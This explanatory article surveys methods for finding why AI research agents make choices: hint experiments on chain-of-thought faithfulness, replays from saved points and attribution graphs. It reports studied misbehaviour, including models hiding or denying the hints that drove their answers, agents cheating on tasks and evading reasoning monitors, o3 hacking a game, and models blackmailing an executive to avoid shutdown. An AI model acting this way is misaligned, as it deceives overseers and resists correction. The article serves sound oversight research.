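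On data from a well-known minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout. In another application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An operator who read only its stated intention would have been misled. The intention may still have been sincere, because, as Gunsilius and colleagues point out, inspecting the data and revising an analysis can be enough to make the choice depend on the results.

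Researchers can also vary the instructions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares ordinary runs with runs in which the prompt told the agent to select, from the defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. With Claude Code, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, well within the uncertainty, but the agent's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. The instruction therefore seems to have mainly affected how the agent interpreted its results.

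In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), overall accuracy stayed stable or improved under similar prompts. But on tasks where the correct response was to report missing data or code, accuracy fell from 100 to 70 per cent for Claude Code and from 90 to 60 per cent for OpenAI's Codex.

### From a short list to a research direction

Choosing four datasets or one of five results is a much smaller decision than choosing a research direction. The invented task also lacked information that might normally matter more than list position, such as a benchmark's reputation. Luo and colleagues expect the faults to appear in other tasks, but they advise caution in generalizing to other systems and fields.

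The reversed-score test comes closest to a choice of direction, because both systems can use the winning result as the starting point for further experiments. But the test stops at the choice, so it doesn't measure how far later work would have diverged.

A larger difficulty is that agents usually write their own options. In the weekend example, reordering the archive or swapping its scores can't show why the archive held only those two ideas. To investigate that, the operator would have to change what the agent read before it wrote the ideas.

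## Hint experiments and the gap between written reasoning and cause

The experiments with reordered lists and reversed test scores showed what changed a system's choice. A hint experiment also checks the model's own account of the choice. Researchers plant a hint that pushes a model towards a particular answer, then read its reasoning trace to see whether the model mentions the hint.

### Planting a cause

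In an invented example, a model picks option B in a four-option chemistry question. The researchers choose C at random from the wrong options and ask the question again, adding a sentence at the top saying that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is C. If the model stays with B, they set the case aside. If it switches to C, they count the case as influenced and read the reasoning trace. The model may have written that it was deferring to the professor, or it may have given a chemical argument for C without mentioning the professor.

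The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the model acknowledges the hint / all influenced cases

If 300 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and the model acknowledges the hint in 120 of those, the acknowledgement rate is 40 per cent. The other 700 answers don't count, even where the model mentioned the hint and disagreed with it.

In this experiment somebody knows a cause in advance, which is never true of an ordinary log. The two inputs differ only in the hint, so the hint should explain the switch. A single pair of answers can still mislead, because a model may change its answer after a harmless rewording. Suppose it does so on 12 per cent of questions, and the new answers are spread evenly over the other three options. Then 4 per cent of all answers would land on the hinted option by chance. If 20 per cent of all answers switched to that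 option, a fifth of those switches would have nothing to do with the hint, and for them a trace that didn't mention the hint would be accurate. Asking each version of the question many times would show how large that share is.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They suggested answers to the models, or arranged worked examples so that the correct options followed a positional pattern. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations.

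In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent (Exame, 2026). Non-reasoning models probably mention hints even less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models named the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models did.

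### Where newer models stand

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, some from early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with and without six kinds of hint. The five hints that add text changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the acknowledgement rate.

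DeepSeek R1 was in both studies, and its rate went from 39 to 74.8 per cent, so the difference between 25 and 70 per cent can't be read as a one-year rise. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. Comparisons within his study are fairer, and there DeepSeek's newer model scored about 15 points higher than R1.

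The choice of judge also matters a great deal. Young scored the same traces with a second method that first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
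| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint is the most instructive. The word search accepts any mention of an expert's belief, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A model can write "the professor thinks C, but let me work it out", reason its way to C, and satisfy only the word search. If this explains the gap, the models almost always mentioned the professor but, in nearly half of the cases, didn't present his opinion as a reason for their answer. An operator who searches a log for a suspected cause could likewise mistake a mention of it for a stated reason.

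Evidence on newer agents is less precise but closer to research work. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents security tasks with explicit rules and used a monitoring model to check their reasoning and actions for violations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the agents often left the prohibited step out of their reasoning. In some runs, though, a model considered whether a step counted as cheating and then took it, so an investigator could find that deliberation in the trace.

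OpenAI's newest models haven't clearly improved on this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. Neither finding comes from a hint experiment, so neither shows how the models would score on Young's questions.

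### Omission and invention

When a model leaves the hint out of its trace, the reasons it wrote down may still have influenced its answer. In a case of omission, the chemical argument moved the model toward C and the professor's opinion tipped the balance. In a case of invention, the hint settled the answer, and the model would have produced some argument for C whatever the chemistry.

Chen and colleagues came closest to showing that models invent their reasons when they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. According to Young, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time, even as training made them use the hints more. Exame adds that they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing a hint in the question while demonstrably using one. Such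 a denial can mislead an operator more than silence, because it looks like evidence that the hint has already been ruled out as a cause.

An operator should respond differently to the two faults. In the weekend example, suppose the agent picked the optimiser partly because it came first in the list. If the agent only omitted this, the operator should keep the jumpy error curve in the explanation and add list position. If the curve played no part in the choice and the agent invented that reason, the operator should remove the curve from the explanation.

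The basic hint experiment can't separate these cases, because it changes only the hint. The researchers would also have to keep the hint and change a fact that the chemical argument depends on, much as the operator would replace the jumpy curve with a smooth one.

Even an argument that exists only because of the hint may help to produce the answer, since the model writes the argument first.

### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

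Zaman and Srivastava (2025) base their objection on this point in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at the ACL language-processing conference in July 2026. They argue that the hint experiment tests whether a known influence appears in a model's trace, which is narrower than testing whether the trace is faithful. A trace compresses a large calculation into a few sentences, so it has to leave something out. They would call many traces that fail the test incomplete, and reserve "unfaithful" for those that don't reflect the calculation.

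They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80 per cent of the influenced traces failed to mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to those traces. One replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. By this measure, more than 20 per cent of the traces were faithful in many settings, and up to 60 per cent in one. The other test alters the model's weights so that it unlearns a single reasoning step, then checks whether the answer it gives without a trace changes. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that they could test this way contained a step that mattered.

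Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For a question with n responses that switched to the hinted answer, c of which mention the hint, the estimate is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 such responses mention the hint, there are 120 possible sets of three, and 56 of them contain no mention. The chance of seeing at least one mention in three traces is then 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single trace.

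With the professor hint, one model reached almost 90 per cent by 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 50. Extra samples made little difference in these small models when the hints were tags or black squares beside an answer. Zaman and Srivastava interpret this contrast as evidence that the model often uses the professor hint but doesn't always write it down. That is reasonable, though they accept that the measure can't show whether the model silently relied on the hint or was only occasionally faithful on any one question. The 20 per cent figure applies to an operator with one trace from one run.

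Their most informative test splits the hint's effect into two parts. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. They combined questions and traces from the runs with and without the hint, using only traces that didn't mention it:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

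In an invented case, p is 0.10 with the original question and trace. Adding the professor to the question but keeping the original trace raises p to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. The model's trace from the question with the professor never mentions him, but combining that trace with the original question raises p from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. Most of the professor's influence would therefore pass through the trace.

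With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so these traces influenced the models' decisions and did not merely justify decisions already made.

The objection refutes the blanket claim that traces are worthless, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know why the model chose C. Replacing a trace with dots can show that the text affected the answer, but not that the reasons in it were good or complete. An invented argument could pass the same test. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions, since Chen and colleagues found that traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. Young's comparison across models found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness.

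The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. When they checked it by hand, only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it had found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they reran two of their tests on traces that contained no hint words.

Much of the dispute depends on which question an operator is asking. A trace that omits the professor may correctly describe the steps by which the model got to C. But the professor was the only difference between the run that ended in B and the run that ended in C, so a trace that omits him doesn't explain why the model chose C rather than B, even if the rest of it is accurate.

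### When the model needs the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that reasoning in human language offers a unique opportunity to monitor AI systems for an intent to misbehave. The hint results seem to weaken that argument, though multiple-choice questions may be an unusually hard case for monitoring the trace.

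A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next piece of text. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and those results must contain real information or the model would get the problem wrong. The model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing down any steps. Traces should therefore be more informative about work that the model couldn't have done without them.

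Some evidence fits this. Zaman and Srivastava found that when tags in the question gave the answer away, their direct effect on the answer was generally larger than their indirect effect through the trace. With the black squares, a subtler hint, more of the influence generally passed through the trace. Young cites earlier work in which researchers cut Claude models' traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. Exame also reports tests, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which reading the reasoning helped a monitor find problems it missed when it saw only the actions.

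However, almost none of the traces influenced by the black squares mentioned them. A model can depend on its written reasoning to reach an answer and still not mention what led it to that answer.

How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning also changes between generations. The Stack reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

The argument suggests that a research agent's trace is likely to be a better guide to how the agent pursued a direction than to why it picked that one. The agent probably has to write down a plan for a six-hour experiment to carry it out, but it may not need to write anything down to choose to work on the optimiser rather than the data mix.

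### Reasoning the operator sees only in part

Often the operator can read only a final answer or report, which can leave out much of what is in the trace. In Young's data, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The search was crude, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. An agent's end-of-run report is more like an answer than a trace, so a cause that is missing from the report may still be stated in the reasoning.

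Some providers return a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, or return nothing. With a summary, the operator sees a cause only if the model wrote it down and the summary kept it. If the model names a cause 70 per cent of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions (an invented figure), the operator will see it 35 per cent of the time. When the cause is missing, the operator can't tell whether the model or the summary left it out, so its absence doesn't show that the model was unfaithful.

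Even official evaluators can face restrictions. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI replied that the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Reading the full trace doesn't always help. In one simulation that Exame attributes to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), AISI found that a monitoring model missed 19 per cent of another model's violations when it read only the actions and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The reasoning is usually the main clue to a problem with a choice of direction, since an edit to the optimiser settings looks the same whatever led to it.

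### From exam questions to research directions

Applying the hint results to a research agent assumes that its choices resemble a switch from B to C, which they do closely in some respects and poorly in others.

A hint experiment needs a known cause. Operators can create one by reordering an archive or adding a remark to the brief, as Luo and colleagues did with their lists of datasets. Planting a cause works as well for research directions as for exam questions. But in a run that has already finished, nobody planted a cause, so an operator has no known causes to compare with the trace and can't calculate a faithfulness rate from the log alone.

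The experiment also assumes that a switch to the hinted answer shows the hint's influence. That is plausible when the hinted answer is wrong, because the question itself gives the model little reason to choose it. With a research direction, there is no known correct answer to compare the choice against. If a brief mentions sparse attention and the agent tries it, the agent may have been following the brief, judging the idea good, or both, as a sensible researcher might. The agent might also have proposed sparse attention without the mention, so the operator would need to know how often it does so when the brief leaves it out.

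Irrelevant factors may also have more influence when there is no correct answer. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed 186 of 5,976 answers, or about 3 per cent. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets in its list more than 80 per cent of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a science question gives a model much more basis for choosing than 20 datasets with random names.

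Another assumption is that a good account would name the hint, because the hint was decisive. In research, many weak reasons may apply at once. Suppose directions A and B start with even odds, and ten separate considerations each multiply the odds of A by 1.2. Together they raise the chance of A to about 86 per cent, and without any one of them it would still be about 84 per cent. All ten are causes, but none explains much by itself, so leaving one out of the trace is hardly a fault. Presenting one of the ten as *the* reason would be a more serious error. Hint experiments that look for a single missing cause aren't designed to detect that error.

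Some causes are more likely than others to appear in a trace. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If research agents behave similarly, a useful remark in a paper or an earlier log entry could influence which direction an agent chooses without the agent mentioning it. The omission would be innocent, but the operator would still have the wrong explanation for the choice.

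Finally, an exam answer follows directly from one trace, while a research direction may emerge over hours, through early tests, summaries and reports from sub-agents. Suppose a direction resulted from five successive choices, and the model had an independent 70 per cent chance of naming the main cause of each. The log would then contain all five causes only about 17 per cent of the time. The last trace could be entirely faithful about the last choice and give no clue about the one that mattered, such as an early test that removed the main alternative.

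Long runs offer more text to compare. In August 2026, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they inferred from agents' reasoning and messages that the motive was to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked. They also found spoofing in 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, so an inferred motive needs support from records that the agents couldn't alter.

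The percentages from hint experiments therefore don't apply to research directions, but a research agent can still leave a decisive cause out of its written reasoning, as the models in those experiments did. How much an operator should infer when the reasoning doesn't mention a cause depends on the kind of cause. The models acknowledged a hint least when it reminded them of their own earlier answer, which is also the hint most like a research agent's situation when it reads its log and continues its earlier work.

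Suppose an operator thinks there is an even chance that attachment to earlier work affected a choice. Assume that the agent would acknowledge this influence in 35.5 per cent of cases where it was real, as in Young's experiment, and would claim it in 10 per cent of cases where it was not (an invented figure). The probability then rises from 50 to 78 per cent if the agent cites its earlier work as a reason, but falls only to 42 per cent if the trace doesn't mention it.

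## Replaying a decision many times from a saved point

When the written reasoning doesn't mention a suspected cause, the operator can test that cause directly. They can resample the choice from the decision point, then change one thing in the text the model had there and resample again.

Resampling is useful even without changing the text before the decision, because a trace is only one sample from the distribution of traces the agent could have produced from that text. Other samples can contain different reasons and sometimes different choices.

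### How much one sentence matters

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find the sentences in a trace that most affect the final answer. They took ten maths problems that a small open model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the procedure was as follows:

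1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning, since the model often writes the same thing in other words.
4. Compare the two sets of answers using KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ.

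In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three. The continuations got steadily less accurate from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and accuracy rose sharply. An older test, in which the model is interrupted and must answer immediately, misses this sentence because the conversion has only just begun.

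Across the 20 traces, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. A research direction also begins with a plan, so the method looks well suited to the operator's problem. However, the evidence comes from one small model doing maths.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons models state. In its main scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their traces include sentences that put the model's own survival first. The researchers took 20 such traces from each of four models and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

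A deleted idea can reappear a few sentences later, so the blackmail study kept resampling until the idea no longer returned. Sentences about self-preservation took only about one to four attempts to remove. In continuations where the idea never returned, the KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. A divergence of 0.002 would shift an even choice between two options by about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

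Anyone reading those traces would probably have named self-preservation as the motive. Macar and colleagues don't rule it out, since a drive could affect the model without appearing in these sentences. Deleting a sentence tests only the effect of that sentence, so testing what it describes requires changing the facts or instructions the model was given. In one such experiment, cited in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues removed a prompt instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, and blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 per cent.

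Counting which sentences accompany which choices can also mislead. When Macar and colleagues had a model screen job applicants, "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. A log entry that reads "I will therefore pursue A" may be just as uninformative about why the agent chose A.

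### The effect of a factor

For a choice between A and B, the effect of a factor is

effect = P(A with the factor) − P(A without the factor)

By this formula, with blackmail as the outcome, the instruction in the Claude experiment had an effect of 0.86 − 0.18 = 0.68.

Suppose the agent in the weekend example had also run a short pilot of A, and in the trace it cites the pilot score as its only reason for choosing A. The operator restores the text from just before the model began reasoning about the choice and replays each version 100 times. The figures are invented.

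| Version of the text | Replays that chose A | Effect of the factor | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82 of 100 | | |
| Pilot score removed | 79 of 100 | 3 points | 5.6 points |
| Order of the two ideas reversed | 41 of 100 | 41 points | 6.2 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, each from n replays, it is

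√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the pilot score, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.79 × 0.21/100), or 0.056. A range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate covers the true effect roughly 95 per cent of the time. That range is −8 to +14 points for the pilot score and 29 to 53 points for the order.

List order affected the agent's choice, but the agent's stated reason didn't include it. The pilot score may have had a modest effect or none, so the operator can't conclude that the agent invented the reason. But the score does little to explain why the agent chose A over B when the list was in its original order. Narrowing the range for the score's effect to 3 points either side would take about 1,300 replays of each version.

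Averaged over the two orders, the model still chose A 61.5 per cent of the time, so something other than order, either in the text or in the model's tendencies, also favours A.

Reversing the list halved how often the agent chose A, so at least half of the replays that chose A would have chosen B with the list reversed. If these estimates are right, there is at least an even chance that list order determined the choice in the original run.

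The restart point affects the result. If the operator had restarted after the model wrote that the pilot made A the better bet, the model would probably have chosen A in nearly every replay, whatever the order of the list, because each replay would have included that sentence, which the original order had already influenced.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. One model looks for unexpected behaviour in another, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers sample 30 responses to a prompt, so the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large cause but not a small one. They rely on the measured outcomes and don't treat the investigating model's written explanation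 as established.

### Replaying an agent's actions

Agents make choices through actions as well as sentences. In January 2026, Gerson and Aditya reported an experiment in which agents played a board game against a strong computer opponent. An agent could trade some of its points for a hint or cheat by hacking the game. The researchers replayed four runs by OpenAI's o3 model, 20 times from just before each action and 20 times from just after it.

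In the two runs that ended in cheating, the action that most increased o3's likelihood of cheating was an attempt to read the opponent's source code, even though it returned only an error message and o3 learned nothing useful from it. With 20 replays per point, the standard error of a difference in cheating rates can reach 16 percentage points, and Gerson and Aditya call their evidence moderate. The same method found no clear turning point in GPT-5's runs.

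In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted 47 failed runs of one coding agent and 60 of another from several points along the way, and estimated the chance of success from each point. A sharp fall in that chance marks the stretch where the run went wrong. They also asked AI judges to find the first mistake by reading the transcripts. Judges from different model families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also found mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs, so a reader can evidently find a plausible mistake whether or not it affected the outcome.

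A replay can also make a step seem to have caused an outcome it didn't affect, because restarting from that step reruns every later one. Suppose an agent makes a trivial choice at step 1 and drops idea B at step 5, which it would do in 30 per cent of replays. If the operator restarts from step 1, B survives in 70 per cent of replays, but only because the agent gets another chance at step 5. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, addresses this by looking for the last step at which a replay still changes the outcome, but has tested the rule only on artificial cases with a known cause. Comparing replays from before and after each step, as Gerson and Aditya did, also avoids the problem, because both sets of replays for step 1 rerun step 5.

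Operators can also edit what an agent read. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search agent found, leaves everything before that point unchanged, and replays the run from there. The same edit could test whether a particular paper led a research agent to pursue a direction.

The operator could also test for attachment to earlier work, which models in the hint experiments seldom acknowledged, by presenting the agent's earlier log entries as another agent's work. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a similar experiment on wrong claims. Researchers kept the wording of each claim but presented it as a message from a user, tool or memory instead of the model's own thought. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

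### What the operator must have saved

A replay needs five things from the original run:

- the exact text the model had when it chose, after any compaction, including its instructions and the descriptions of its tools
- the model version
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's text is
- the tool outputs, word for word
- the state of the files and of any programs still running

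The full history on disk can't replace the first item, because it would restore anything the summary left out. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) used alternative continuations to measure the effect of individual compactions, and found that most did mild harm and a few did severe damage.

A replay should take earlier tool outputs from the log, because repeating a web search may return a different page. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that lets agents return to an earlier point, does this and also resets the files to match.

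If the model chooses in a single reply, the operator needs only the text and the model to replay the decision. If it opens files or runs quick tests before deciding, the operator also needs a working copy of its environment, and errors in that copy can be hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The copies matched the originals in every recorded field, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

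The copies agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the fault. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position as well, all 24 matched. The test used no language model, and the final scores never differed, so nobody knows how often such a fault would change an agent's choice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how well unedited replays match the original run before drawing conclusions from edited ones, and they found no earlier method that reported this measurement.

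It may be impossible to reproduce a decision exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers. Shah notes that the output varies even at temperature zero, and that some current models may not accept a temperature setting. This matters less when the operator is estimating how likely a decision is, provided the variation is the same in every version being compared.

### Retired models and withheld reasoning

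Once a provider retires a model, the operator can no longer replay it to estimate how likely it was to choose A. Replays on a successor estimate the successor's odds, which can be very different. The source-code attempt that mattered for o3 had no clear counterpart in GPT-5. In another test, Kimi K2.5 often warned investors about a company's conduct, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. The substitute model that Luo and colleagues used in The AI Scientist-v2 was fine for testing the system, but replays on it would not have explained an old run. Replays made before the retirement remain valid, and an operator who uses an open model can keep a copy of it.

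If the provider withholds the reasoning, the operator can't restart the model from the middle of its trace. A summary can't replace the reasoning, because the model didn't write the summary and can't continue from it. Gerson and Aditya could replay only whole actions, so they couldn't tell whether o3's attempt to read the source code mattered in itself or the reasoning before it did.

Some models carry hidden reasoning forward from earlier turns, so a context restored without it is incomplete. Gerson and Aditya saw that models without their earlier reasoning often reconsidered whether to buy a hint and reached a different conclusion.

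### Edits the model would not have produced

An edit can fail to change a choice because the new text looks out of place. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the blackmail traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces changed the outcome little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail completely. A handwritten edit that makes no difference is therefore weak evidence that the factor was unimportant.

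The same can happen with facts. o3 played an official game differently after losing a practice game, but telling it in the prompt that it had lost had little effect. In the weekend example, if the jumpy error curve is replaced with a smooth one, the log could still contain earlier remarks about the jumps, and the model might react to the contradiction. Editing the history but not the files can create a similar mismatch. Reversing a list is a cleaner change because the archive could easily have had either order.

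### Causes that act together

The invented replays so far changed one factor at a time. Suppose the operator now reverses the order and also removes the pilot score, and the model chooses A in 20 of 100 replays. With the order reversed, removing the score lowers A's share by 21 percentage points, from 41% to 20%, compared with 3 points in the original order. The advantage of coming first had hidden the score's effect, so an operator who stopped after the first three versions would have underestimated it.

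Singh, Kroiz and colleagues describe such a case from the investor test in *Why Did My Model Do That?* Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company that, according to a file it read, sold surveillance technology to a government agency in Myanmar. It added a warning in 65 per cent of runs. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate noticeably once the researchers had removed several other motives. Removing the ethically troubling content had the largest single effect, cutting the rate to 35 per cent, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the researchers removed several factors together.

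Shah divides credit between interacting steps using Shapley values, which average what each step adds over every combination of the others. If a failure needs two mistakes, each gets half the blame. Each additional step doubles the number of combinations, and ten steps have 1,024, so Shah estimates the average from a random sample.

### Directions that form gradually

Sometimes no single step has a large effect. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and moved the opening sentences of each into a prompt that lacked the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this nudged reasoning, because the hint slightly biases many small decisions about what to recall or whether to check a step.

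A research direction could form in the same way over several days. If forty log entries each made another variation on low-rank attention slightly more likely, removing any one of them would barely change the next proposal. The operator would have to remove them in groups, or restart from much earlier in the run and let the agent build a new history. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports that causes often lie far from the behaviour they produce and act through several intermediate steps, so an operator who searches only the last few entries may miss them.

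### What replays cost

Replaying a choice takes fairly little compute if the operator stops each replay as soon as the model has chosen. The three versions in the table need 300 short continuations. A sentence-by-sentence search needs far more, because running 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences takes 14,400 for a single trace. Gerson and Aditya spent about $3,000 in two weeks studying simple games, nearly all of it on model calls.

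Letting the agent carry out its experiments in each replay takes much more compute. If a direction takes six hours on eight GPUs, 300 replays need 14,400 GPU-hours, six times what the vision transformer project used in ten weeks. The operator needs such replays only to learn what the choice led to, or how a direction formed over several experiments.

Researchers are trying to predict which steps are worth replaying. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) ranks the events in a log by their likely effect without running anything. On unfamiliar kinds of trace, its top five picks included most of the events that a fixed reference method rated as important (a recall of 0.93), but it doesn't yet handle replays that vary by chance. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses a predictor where full replays would take too many resources, and corrects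 it at random points. An operator could use such a ranking to choose five decision points out of several hundred and replay only those.

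## Looking for the reason inside the model

A replay can show that an agent chooses differently when the operator reverses a list, but not what happened inside the model between reading the list and writing the choice. The model may have rated idea A as more promising because it was listed first, or it may have picked the first item without evaluating either idea. These two problems need different fixes but could produce the same trace. The operator might be able to distinguish them by examining the model's activations.

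A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for that token, called activations. A single activation is rarely interpretable on its own, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that tend to appear with one recognisable idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

### A calculation that ran backwards

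Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million features that are easier to label than the model's own neurons. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, its edges show how strongly one feature raised or lowered another, and its end point is the next token. They removed the weak connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

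When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the main path in the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so this path was only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered Sacramento.

They used the same method to compare written reasoning with the calculation behind it. In one problem, the model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. It gave the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplied by 5, which reads like an ordinary forward calculation. In the graph, though, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755,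 so a reader who checked the figure might have attributed the difference to rounding.

Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the answer the user suggested, the written reasoning consistently ended at that answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, and the graph showed a real calculation of the root.

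Varying the suggestion would be enough to show that it caused the answer, even without seeing inside the model. The graph also shows how the suggestion led to the answer. The suggestion produced the intermediate figure, so the figure can't have been an independent reason for the answer. A basic hint experiment can't distinguish between a model leaving out a cause and inventing a reason, but here the graph gives fairly direct evidence that the model invented one.

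The method doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion rather than admitting that it couldn't compute the cosine. It treats the model's attention patterns from the original run as fixed, so it can't trace why the model drew on the user's 4 at all. This gap would matter a great deal for a research agent, because why the agent relied on one log entry rather than another is largely a question about attention.

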